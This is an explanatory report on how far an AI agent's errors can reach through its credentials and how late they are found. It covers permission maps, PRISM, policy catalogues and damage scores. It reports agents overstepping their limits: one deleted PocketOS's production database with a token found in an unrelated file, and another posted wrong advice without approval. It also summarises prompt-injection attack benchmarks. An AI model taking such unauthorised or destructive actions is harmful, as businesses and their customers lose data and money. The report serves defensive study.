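# Blast radius and late detection when tasks are delegated to AI agents

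## AI agents that hold permissions and run for months

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Most agents in commercial use write software. Others answer customers, sort email or do clerical work that ends in a payment or a changed record. The damage from an agent's mistake depends largely on how much of a company's systems the mistake can harm (its blast radius) and how long it goes unnoticed.

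The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. The software around it, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls scaffolding, gives the model its instructions and the information it needs, then reads its output. When the output requests a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Each such request, for example to write to a database, send an email or make a payment, is a tool call. The tools listed in the paper include web browsers, coding environments and accounts, including bank accounts.

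To act on another system, an agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, which that system accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. The system checks the credential but usually has little information about why the request was made, so a ledger will accept a wrong entry from an authorised account as readily as a right one. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task needs, as one cause of incidents. In one of their cases, an agent had SSH access to a user's computer, which let it control the machine remotely with typed commands. The agent made system changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable.

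### What delegation changes

A chatbot user can read an answer before deciding whether to act on it, but an agent acts first. The person who delegated the work sees a paid invoice or a finished report, but rarely the steps behind it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that agents need new forms of failure detection because they act directly, so a failure can cost money or break a process before anyone has judged the output. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what the user meant.

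How much of an agent's work the user sees is partly the developer's choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement, and treats it as separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every payment, or let a mediocre one pay without asking.

In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent process 400 supplier invoices a day. The agent reads the invoice mailbox, writes ledger entries, updates supplier records and queues bank payments, and it holds a credential for each of these systems. On 1 invoice in 200, it misapplies a supplier's discount rule and the company overpays by £60, which adds up to £120 a day. After 90 days, the agent has overpaid 180 of 36,000 invoices, at a total cost of £10,800.

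No payment bounces during that time. The manager who glances at the daily summary sees an accurate count of 400 invoices processed, and the loss on any single day would hardly justify an afternoon spent looking for it.

### Single long tasks and standing jobs

The invoice agent has a standing job, a task that it repeats on a schedule or on demand for months. A single long task, by contrast, is one run of hours or days, with many steps towards one result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, makes much the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already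 failed.

Late detection means something different in a long task than in a standing job. In a long task, a mistake is found late if many later steps already depend on it, as when a wrong assumption in the first hour affects everything up to the ninth. The person may still be able to reject the whole result on delivery. In a standing job such as handling invoices, the runs hardly depend on one another, and each invoice is right or wrong by itself. Detection is late when the same mistake has gone out many times, and there is no delivery day on which somebody would naturally inspect all the work.

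A standing job can share some of the risks of a long task. Partnership on AI lists memory that persists across sessions as one of the features that make failures subtler and more likely to cascade, and a standing job can have such a memory without anyone planning it. The invoice agent writes supplier records and later reads them back, so a wrong entry in March can affect payments in April, much as an early mistake affects the rest of a long task.

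### Fault, error, failure and the delay

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the fault in the invoice agent is an ambiguous sentence in its instructions about one kind of discount. The fault is dormant for 199 out of 200 invoices because they don't carry that discount. The remaining invoice does, which activates the fault, and the agent puts an amount £60 too high in the payment queue. That incorrect amount is an error. It becomes a failure only when the money is paid, so a clerk can still prevent the failure by correcting the queue before the bank run.

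Where the failure occurs depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the agent alone, it has already failed when it queues the wrong amount. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one component's failure acts as an external fault on the next component that relies on it, which may then fail too. A misread discount can therefore lead to a wrong cash forecast in a department whose staff have never heard of the agent.

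Under their definition, a service can also fail while complying with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters for agents because their specification is often a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. If the company wrote the discount rule down wrongly, the agent can follow it exactly and overpay every time, and a test that compares its work with its instructions will pass.

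Three terms put these events on a clock. Onset is the moment from which the agent's work is wrong. Discovery is the moment at which someone able to act learns of the failure, so an alert in a mailbox that nobody opens does not count. Detection delay is the time between the two:

detection delay = time of discovery − time of onset

Onset can come long after the fault. The ambiguous sentence may be in the instructions from January but do no harm until a supplier introduces a new discount in March, in which case the detection delay is counted from March. The loss also continues after discovery, until correct service resumes. Avižienis and colleagues call the whole period of incorrect service an outage. If the company discovers the overpayments on day 90 and needs five more days to correct the agent, which keeps working in the meantime, the loss rises from £10,800 to £11,400.

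They also separate signaled failures, which a detecting mechanism reports to the user, from unsignaled ones. The mechanism itself can go wrong in either direction, by raising a false alarm or by staying quiet during a real failure. What people who run agents tend to call a silent failure, one during which every automatic indicator reports normal operation, is an unsignaled failure in this vocabulary. (Avižienis and colleagues keep "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the opposite situation, since missing output is at least something a user can notice.)

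Limited evidence suggests that a good share of an agent's mistakes recur on the same tasks rather than occurring at random. METR reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Processing invoices is very different from these software tasks, but if the pattern carries over, an agent doing a standing job will get the same kind of case wrong each time it comes up. Those errors would not stand out as a bad day, and running the agent twice to compare the answers would often produce the same wrong answer.

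### How people use agents now

The best public figures on everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and they mostly cover programming. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn (from when the agent starts work to when it stops) lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

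People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible for a programmer who is watching the agent's output, but nobody is watching a standing job that runs overnight.

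Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is best read as an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

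The 0.8% average is reassuring, but it is a poor guide to any particular agent. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and jobs with many file edits count for more than jobs that need few steps. Partnership on AI classifies financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. If the invoice agent makes five tool calls per invoice and one queues a payment, a fifth of its calls lead to an action in that category.

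Anthropic's data includes standing jobs. Two groups of calls that scored high for autonomy were routine health checks on computer systems and monitoring email for urgent business messages. Both scored low for risk, at 1.1 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. But each score covers a single call, and a single £60 overpayment would probably look harmless too. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate calls from its customers' agents into sessions, so the data cannot show how small errors add up or how many months such a job has been running.

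Agents at OpenAI already do far more work than anyone could follow step by step. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays OpenAI's own figures showing that daily agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. That is about 45 hours of work per person per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The work is also not reliable enough to go unread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

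Agents look more capable on benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

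This dispute matters less for a standing job than it may seem. The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Processing an invoice takes a clerk a few minutes, well within any horizon either side would defend, and the hypothetical agent already handles 99.5% of its invoices correctly. METR does not publish horizons even for 99% reliability, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The problem is the 0.5% of invoices the agent gets wrong, because it makes these errors every day and has access to the company's money.

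So far the agent's mistake has affected one payment at a time, but the same credentials would let the agent overwrite a supplier's bank details, which every later payment to that supplier depends on. The £10,800 total is based on somebody noticing on day 90, and nothing in the arrangement ensures that anybody will.

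## What blast radius means and how to map it

The invoice agent's discount mistake cost £10,800, but the agent's blast radius is everything that an error could damage with the credentials it holds, whether or not the error ever happens. A company can work this out before it switches the agent on. Most of the effort goes into finding which access leads to further access.

### Where the term comes from

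Cloud engineers use the term "blast radius," which Kang (2025) defines in a presentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the maximum impact that a system failure might have. The usual way to limit it is to split a large service into isolated parts. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares these parts to the watertight compartments in a ship's hull, which are separated by walls called bulkheads so that a single hole floods only one compartment.

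The company could build bulkheads for its invoices by running four agents, each with credentials for a different quarter of the suppliers. If one agent then overwrote every bank account number it could find, three quarters of the suppliers would be unaffected. The discount error would still be as common as before, because all four agents would follow the same ambiguous sentence. Separate credentials limit how far one agent's action reaches, but they don't contain a fault that all the agents share.

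Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is a good fit for an agent that nobody is attacking. They also saw it as a guide to where a system needs internal barriers.

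### What blast radius leaves out

Blast radius has two parts, reach and harm. Reach is the set of systems and records that an agent's action can change or expose, directly or through further steps. Harm is the damage an error could do there.

An agent's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can influence it. Anyone can email the invoice mailbox, so anyone can put text in front of the agent. If the company accepted mail only from known suppliers, the attack surface would shrink, but the agent could still damage the same systems.

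Blast radius is also separate from the likelihood of error. A better model might misapply the discount on 1 invoice in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, but its credentials would still give it access to the payment queue. The severity of one action doesn't determine the blast radius either. An overpayment of £60 is minor, but an agent that can make it may also be able to do something far worse.

Likelihood is best left out of the map because nobody can predict an agent's behaviour very well. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, observe that systems typically check a user's permissions once, at login, and then leave them fixed, while an agent's behaviour varies with whatever it reads. With the same permission to read email, an agent can summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links. Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for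 every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. But if the payroll system rejects the agent's requests, nobody needs to predict whether the agent will make one. This protection lasts only as long as the agent can't find another credential that the payroll system accepts.

### Drawing the map

The map therefore has to start from the agent's effective permissions, which are everything it can do with the credentials it has or can find. These permissions usually include more than the owner meant to allow.

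The procedure has three steps. First, list systems and important sets of records as the nodes of the map, including those the agent is not supposed to touch. Next, draw an arrow, which graph theory calls an edge, from A to B wherever access to A gives access to B. Draw one too wherever a change in A carries over into B, as when someone copies figures from one into the other. Finally, mark the systems that the agent's own credentials open, add every node that an arrow leads to from a marked node, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. In symbols, if R₀ is the starting set, then

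Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every node that an arrow from Rₙ leads to

and the reach is the set at which this stops growing. An arrow that stands for copied data counts only if the agent can change the original. Being able to read the ledger would not let the agent alter a report based on it.

The invoice agent's owner would list four systems. But suppose the mailbox account also opens the company's shared drive, because the office software uses one login for both, and an analyst once saved a key to the data warehouse in a file on that drive. The warehouse holds copies of the company's customer and payroll data.

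| Round | System | Why the agent reaches it | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Invoice mailbox | Own credential | Read mail, and also send it |
| Start | Ledger | Own credential | Write entries |
| Start | Supplier records | Own credential | Change records, including bank details |
| Start | Payment queue | Own credential | Add payments |
| 1 | Shared drive | The mailbox login also opens it | Read and change files |
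| 1 | Tax return | The accountant builds it from the ledger | Distort figures indirectly |
| 1 | Cash forecast | The treasury team builds it from the payment queue | Distort figures indirectly |
| 2 | Data warehouse | A file on the drive contains a key | Read and change everything |
| 3 | Customer credit limits | A nightly program calculates them from the warehouse | Distort limits indirectly |

The list has grown from four systems to nine. The last is a surprise because it means an agent that pays suppliers can affect how much credit the company gives its customers. Nobody gave the agent permission to do this. It can do so because of a shared login, a forgotten file and a nightly program, each of which somebody set up for a sensible reason.

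The map also helps in deciding what to fix. Deleting the key from the drive cuts off the warehouse and the credit limits, leaving seven systems within reach. Replacing the key with a read-only one protects the credit limits but still exposes the payroll data. The best single change is a login that opens only the mailbox, which cuts off the drive and everything beyond it and leaves six systems. The tax return is one of those six, and no permission change can remove it while the agent's job is to write ledger entries.

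Read-only keys are not always available. Datta explains in *Railway's security incident* (2026) that a credential for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, cannot be limited to certain tables or to reading. Anyone who finds the connection string can read and write the whole database. On a map, a file that contains such a string should have an arrow to every table in the database, even if the string was saved for a harmless reason.

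### How PRISM finds the arrows

Drawing arrows by hand is feasible for nine systems but tedious for an agent with dozens of tools. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) automates the work for agents that get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. The nodes in its map are tools instead of systems, and two rules determine the arrows between them.

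One rule is to compare the tools' published descriptions and add an edge to the map from tool A to tool B if A's output includes a field whose data type fits a required input of B. For example, the invoice agent's search tool might return a supplier number, which the tool that changes bank details requires, so an edge connects them.

The other rule uses records of test runs in which the agent had every tool available. If text from A's output reappears in later calls to B more often than a set threshold, the rule adds an edge from A to B to the map. This is meant to catch credentials. In the invoice example, the file-reading tool would return the warehouse key, and a later database query would contain it.

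Luo and colleagues then measure blast radius as a fraction. They label a tool high-risk if it has irreversible side effects or can send data out, pick the tool where the trouble starts, and follow the edges through all the tools the agent is allowed to use:

blast radius = high-risk tools within reach ÷ all high-risk tools

Their method looks for a set of permissions that keeps this fraction small even for the worst starting point, while still letting the agent complete most of its tasks. They consider an attacker who hides instructions in text the agent reads, but the reach is the same if the agent makes a mistake. The fraction is a count, so a tool that posts a message counts the same as a tool that deletes a database. Estimating damage also requires a value for each node.

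PRISM finds out which tools a task needs by removing them in a sandbox, a test environment that it can reset after each run, and checking whether the agent still succeeds. One test agent had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, and its task was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool that reads files from cloud storage, and to 8% without the tool that creates bug reports. The agent had used the command line to search the logs in 31% of runs, but its success rate didn't measurably change when that tool was removed, because it read a copy of the logs instead. A company that kept every tool its agent used often would have kept the command line, one of the most dangerous tools on the list. With the reduced permissions, a hidden instruction in a log could reach only one of the 21 high-risk tools, the one that creates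 bug reports.

Across three public benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools, the average blast radius fell from 100% with all tools allowed to 15.9%, while the success rate fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. The best competing method reduced the average blast radius to 33.8%. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 attacks with hidden instructions, and the share in which the agent carried out a high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that required write permission, as the invoice agent does for its ledger.

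The company could try the same thing on a test copy of its systems by withdrawing the permission to change bank details and checking whether the agent still processes invoices. If it does, a clerk can make the occasional change by hand. But a test week might include no credit notes or year-end adjustments, so a permission that is rarely needed could look unnecessary. PRISM assumes that the mix of tasks stays much the same, and Luo and colleagues did not study agents that run for months.

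They checked the map against what agents could actually reach. In 200 random combinations of permissions and starting points, it covered 93.8% of the tools reached. It also included an average of 0.7 extra tools, mainly because it connected tools whose data types matched but whose data meant different things. These extra connections waste a reviewer's time but are otherwise harmless.

Missing edges are more serious. In all seven missed cases, a credential had passed through natural language. For example, a note on the shared drive might explain that the warehouse password is the company's name followed by the year it was founded. An agent could work out the password from this, but the rule would miss the connection because it only matches text that reappears word for word. The threshold would also exclude a credential that an agent uses once in a thousand runs. It's therefore worth searching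 files and code directly for stored credentials, as well as studying what the agent did with them in tests.

### Permissions that do harm only together

The invoice agent can send money to a stranger because it can both change suppliers' bank details and queue payments. It could not send money itself without permission to queue payments, and if it could not change bank details, any payment would at least go to a real supplier's account. Accounts departments have long given these two duties to different people, and a company that gives both to one agent removes that separation.

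Confidential data raises the same problem. The agent needs permission to read supplier records, and permission to send email looks harmless, but the two together let the agent email a supplier's bank details to anyone. A reviewer who considers each permission separately will approve both.

*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) examines how such combinations add up in an agent's catalogue, the full list of tools available to it. Some control software attaches a policy to each tool, stating what the tool may read and where its output may go, and then follows the data from tool to tool. This can stop a confidential document from leaving the company as a summary in an email, even if each step looks permissible on its own. It works only if the policies are right, and one confidential source whose policy wrongly allows its data to leave is enough to make a leak possible.

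Suppose each policy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A policy is right with probability 1 − p, and all M policies are right with probability (1 − p)^M, so

chance of at least one opening = 1 − (1 − p)^M

When p, the error rate per policy, is 8%, the software blocks 92% of attempted leaks, however large the catalogue is. But larger catalogues are more likely to have at least one opening. In Karunanithi's simulations, 22% of catalogues with 10 tools and 3 confidential sources had one, compared with over 99% of catalogues with 200 tools and 60 confidential sources. Reducing the figure for the larger catalogues to 5% would require an error rate below 1 in 1,000 per policy. The invoice agent can read six systems directly, including the drive and the warehouse, so at an error rate of 8% the chance of an opening would be 39%.

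The assumption of independence is too pessimistic. Karunanithi had 15 AI models write policies for 114 real tools. The policies blocked 89% of attacks on average, yet 9 of the 15 catalogues were open. Independent errors at the measured rate would have left practically all of them open. Instead, errors clustered by author, with some models making very few and others repeating the same kind. Based on a smaller test with the same models, Karunanithi estimates that a catalogue of 200 tools behaves as if it contained about 5 independent decisions, not 60. At an error rate of 8%, that lowers the chance of an opening to about 35%, but a careless author tends to leave many openings at once.

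Good policies may still leave an opening. When the three most capable models were given the organisation's written rules, they made one error of this kind in 279 decisions. The catalogue with that error blocked 92 of 93 attacks but still had an opening. Tests can also miss openings if they cover only one way out. In one simulation, a test limited to web requests found openings in 30% of the large catalogues, while one that also covered email and files found them in over 99%.

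These figures are about reach, since they give the share of catalogues in which a leak is possible. Karunanithi did not estimate how often an agent would stumble on the opening or an attacker would find it, so a company still needs to judge how likely a leak is.

### PocketOS: a token that opened more than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according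 to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026).

The agent used an access token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes him as saying that he had no idea it could also delete production data and would not have stored it had he known. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, confirms that the token had the widest available scope, with access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process did not make the choice obvious.

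The backups were also within reach, because Railway kept them with the volume they were meant to protect. Railway's *Backups* documentation states, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A complete map would have had arrows from the code files to the token, from the token to every volume in the account, and from the production volume to its backups. Crane didn't know about at least the second of these connections. A map based on an interview with him would have been wrong, so the place to find out what a token allows is the system that issued it.

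Early reports overstated the permanent loss. Jacobs wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that later data was gone, and Techzine also reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. Neither article mentions that Railway recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite. PocketOS therefore probably got everything back, though no outside party seems to have checked. Before the recovery, its staff spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and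 emails.

The recovery does not make the blast radius smaller, because Crane could not have counted on it. In *Database Recovery*, the user persone950 asked Railway's support forum to restore a production database deleted by mistake and received an automated reply that Railway does not recover data lost through a user's own actions. Railway has since extended its website's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through its API, which is more dependable protection than hoping for a recovery.

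Abdelwahab argues that agents have no real sense of blast radius, since they may not know that a business depends on a volume. That may be true, but Crane didn't know what the token could do either. Crane's agent already had a rule against running destructive commands unasked, so an instruction to be careful would have helped little. If the token had been limited to web domains, the agent's guess would have been harmless.

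Accounts and providers belong on the map too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how a fund managing $124 billion kept copies of its data in more than one region, and Google Cloud deleted them all. The fund recovered using a backup with another company. On a map, Google Cloud would be a single node with an arrow to each of the deleted copies, because they all depended on it.

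### Meta: a path through a person

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to Futurism, the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, another employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

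A Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and should have checked it. This is a fair description of the agent's permissions. A map of its credentials would have ended at the forum, and PRISM's rules would not have extended it, because the advice was in ordinary language and the employee acted on it with their own credentials. PRISM's seven missed cases happened in a similar way, except that the agent itself acted on the words.

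But the data would not have been exposed without the agent's post. The definition of reach includes harm "through further steps" and does not require software to take them, so Meta's incident is a reason to include people on the map.

The map also needs a node for each person who acts on the agent's output, wherever it goes, with an arrow from the output to the person and from the person to whatever their credentials can change. Because a person can refuse to act, these arrows need a label stating what the person checks first. At Meta, a footer identified the author as a bot, but this evidently was not enough to stop the mistake.

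A map that includes people can soon include everything, which makes it useless for deciding what to protect. Hundreds of engineers may read a forum, and between them they can probably change most of the company's systems. One way to keep the map manageable is to include only people who are expected to act on the output and who normally do so without consulting another source. Readers of an internal forum for technical questions would qualify, since they go there for answers they can use. Calculating the reach both with and without the arrows through people also helps a reviewer see which harm calls for a narrower credential and which calls for a better check.

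The invoice agent has a path like this too. Suppose it writes in its daily summary that it cannot file invoices because the finance folder is closed, and recommends opening the folder to all staff. The manager forwards the summary to an IT administrator, who opens the folder and exposes the salary files in it. The agent never had permission to change who can open the folder, and its access logs would contain nothing unusual. If the administrator had to ask the folder's owner first, someone who knows what is in the folder would consider the change before it was made.

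## Estimating the damage from one error

The map of the invoice agent's reach lists nine systems, but a distorted cash forecast and an empty ledger are very different losses. To compare them, the company has to estimate how often each error will happen and what it will cost. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and by the share of it the bank will not recover. Their version for agents is

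expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius replaces the amount owed. Severity is lower when someone is likely to detect the harm and can repair it, so a wrong payment is less severe if the bank can recall it. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their figures are illustrative. Most published scores include only some of the factors multiplied here.

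### Scores based on permissions and connections

The simplest scores need only a list of what an account may do. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, arranges a customer's resources as a tree. The whole organisation is at the top, groups for departments or regions come below it, and subscriptions, which hold the databases and servers, are at the bottom. Parisel (2025), in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces*, measures how far apart an account's permissions lie in this tree. For any two permissions, d is the depth of the lowest point that sits above both, counted from 0 at the top:

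distance = m ÷ 2^(2d + 1)

Here m is 2 if the account can both read and write data at the higher of the two places, and 1 if it can do only one. The blast radius is the largest distance between any two of the account's permissions. If the account has a single permission, d is the depth of that permission.

Suppose the invoice agent can read and write one subscription in the finance group, two levels below the top. Its score is 2 ÷ 2^5, or 1/16. If it gains the same access to a subscription in the sales group, the lowest point above both is the top of the tree, and the score rises to the maximum of 1. This increase is a useful sign that one account now spans two departments. But the score would still be 1 if the agent could reach forty subscriptions. Limiting the agent to a single table in each would not lower the score, because Parisel treats access to part of a subscription as access to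 all of it. The score also does not account for probability, money or recovery, and it would exclude the warehouse key on the shared drive if that key belongs to a different account.

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, bring in probability. They work for ColorTokens, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments. They give each connection between two machines a chance that an intruder on the first can use it to take over the second. The chance is high for remote login and low for a database port. If several routes lead to the same machine, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, then

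chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

They extend the routes one connection at a time and collect the results in a matrix, where the entry Pᵢⱼ is the chance that an intruder who starts on machine i compromises machine j. For a network of n machines,

blast-radius estimate = sum of all Pᵢⱼ ÷ n² × 100%

Their example has a web server, an application server and a database, and considers routes of up to two connections. The model treats the first connection as certain to work. An intruder who starts at the web server is certain to reach the application server and has a 30% chance of reaching the database. An intruder who starts at the application server is certain to reach both other machines, and one who starts at the database can reach neither. Counting the starting machine, the expected number of compromised machines is 2.3 from the web server, 3 from the application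 server and 1 from the database. These add up to 6.3 out of a possible 9, which gives an estimate of 70%.

An average over all starting points makes sense for an intruder who could break in anywhere. An agent's credentials fix where it starts, so the company should look only at the row for that starting point, which here gives 100% for an agent on the application server and 33% for one on the database. The average also gives a test server the same weight as the ledger. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that their formula treats routes as independent, although one stolen credential may open several at once. The model also describes an intruder who is trying to spread. An agent that makes a mistake usually isn't trying to, though the PocketOS agent did use another credential it had come across after its own failed.

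### Simulating an action before it runs

A simulation can replace some of these assumed probabilities. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, which checks the repairs that a language model proposes when an online service breaks down. The model may choose from five types of repair, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the system that replays recent measurements, and calculates

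B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

B is the sum of w(s) × p(s | a) over every service s within three connections of the one that action a targets. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. If a restart degrades a service of weight 0.8 for a quarter of the period and one of weight 0.2 throughout, B is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. Cai and colleagues stop at three connections because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot.

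GuardedAct then combines this score with how easily each type of action can be undone:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B(a) ÷ B_max) × (1 − r(a))

The reversibility r(a) ranges from 0.90 for restoring a configuration to 0.10 for a restart, and B_max is the highest score among the repairs proposed for the same incident. Repairs with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person. One weakness is that B_max makes the test relative. A restart with 40% of the highest score gets a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs without review, even if every proposed repair is dangerous.

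Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network, 100 times each. When a language model's repairs ran directly, the system recovered in 64.0% of trials, but the repairs degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. GuardedAct, which limits the model to five types of repair and uses simulation, raised recovery to 87.4% and cut this collateral damage to 5.2%. Limiting the types of repair without simulation cut the damage to 14.2%, which is more than half of the full reduction. GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to a person, while the other methods sent none, so human judgment may explain some of the rest. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but people had to review 80% of actions instead of 5%, and recovery fell from 94% to 65%.

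GuardedAct's formula works for outages, but it would not protect a supplier's bank details. If the invoice agent overwrites an account number, no service slows down or returns an error, so every p is 0 and the calculated blast radius is also 0. An invoice agent mostly causes harm this way, by writing wrong data into systems that keep running normally.

### Measuring what an action changed

To catch wrong data, a test has to compare the contents of the systems before and after the agent's work. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* does this with a benchmark called DamageFlow, which scores the changes themselves and disregards the agent's explanation of them. Its Blast Radius Score has four components:

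BRS = f(resource sensitivity, action impact, propagation, recovery cost)

Here f is the rule that combines them. An overwritten account number would score zero in GuardedAct, but DamageFlow could count it as a change to sensitive data that misdirects later payments and costs money to fix. DamageFlow's score still leaves out how often such an error happens, and it isn't an amount of money, so a company can't compare it with the cost of a safeguard.

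DamageFlow's pilot ran 80 scenarios in test versions of email, document, code and tool systems. Every scenario was an attack that used instructions hidden in text or tool descriptions, hostile tools that interfered with trusted ones, or instructions relayed from one agent to another. Two agents had the same attack-success rate, 20%, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. If each agent faced every scenario once, each score reflects only 16 successful attacks, and a few severe ones could account for most of the gap. Even so, a company that compared the agents by success rate alone would have thought them equally safe. DamageFlow also tested BlastGuard, a control layer that restricts the agent to the permissions a request needs and checks each change before it takes effect. BlastGuard reduced the damage while the agents kept a utility of 87.5% on harmless tasks.

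The scoring method also works for honest errors, because restoring a deleted repository takes the same work whoever deleted it. The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to honest errors, since it depends on how hard the attackers tried. Attack tests probably also overstate the severity of errors in everyday work. Attackers look for valuable targets, whereas the most common honest tool error, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), is a wrong argument, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer.

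Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured damage with no attacker involved by comparing database contents after 2,128 runs of nine models on simulated customer-service and IT tasks. One task required the agent to stop until a board had approved a change, and at least one model from every family tested did damage on it. Khurdi grades each action's severity by its type and gives the run its highest grade, so a run that wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases was graded "low" because reassigning one case is minor. Khurdi kept this method because he lacked a defensible way to weigh the number of records against the kind of harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring scale separately from intensity, so leaking credentials to a thousand people gets the same intensity score as leaking them to one person, but a higher scale score.

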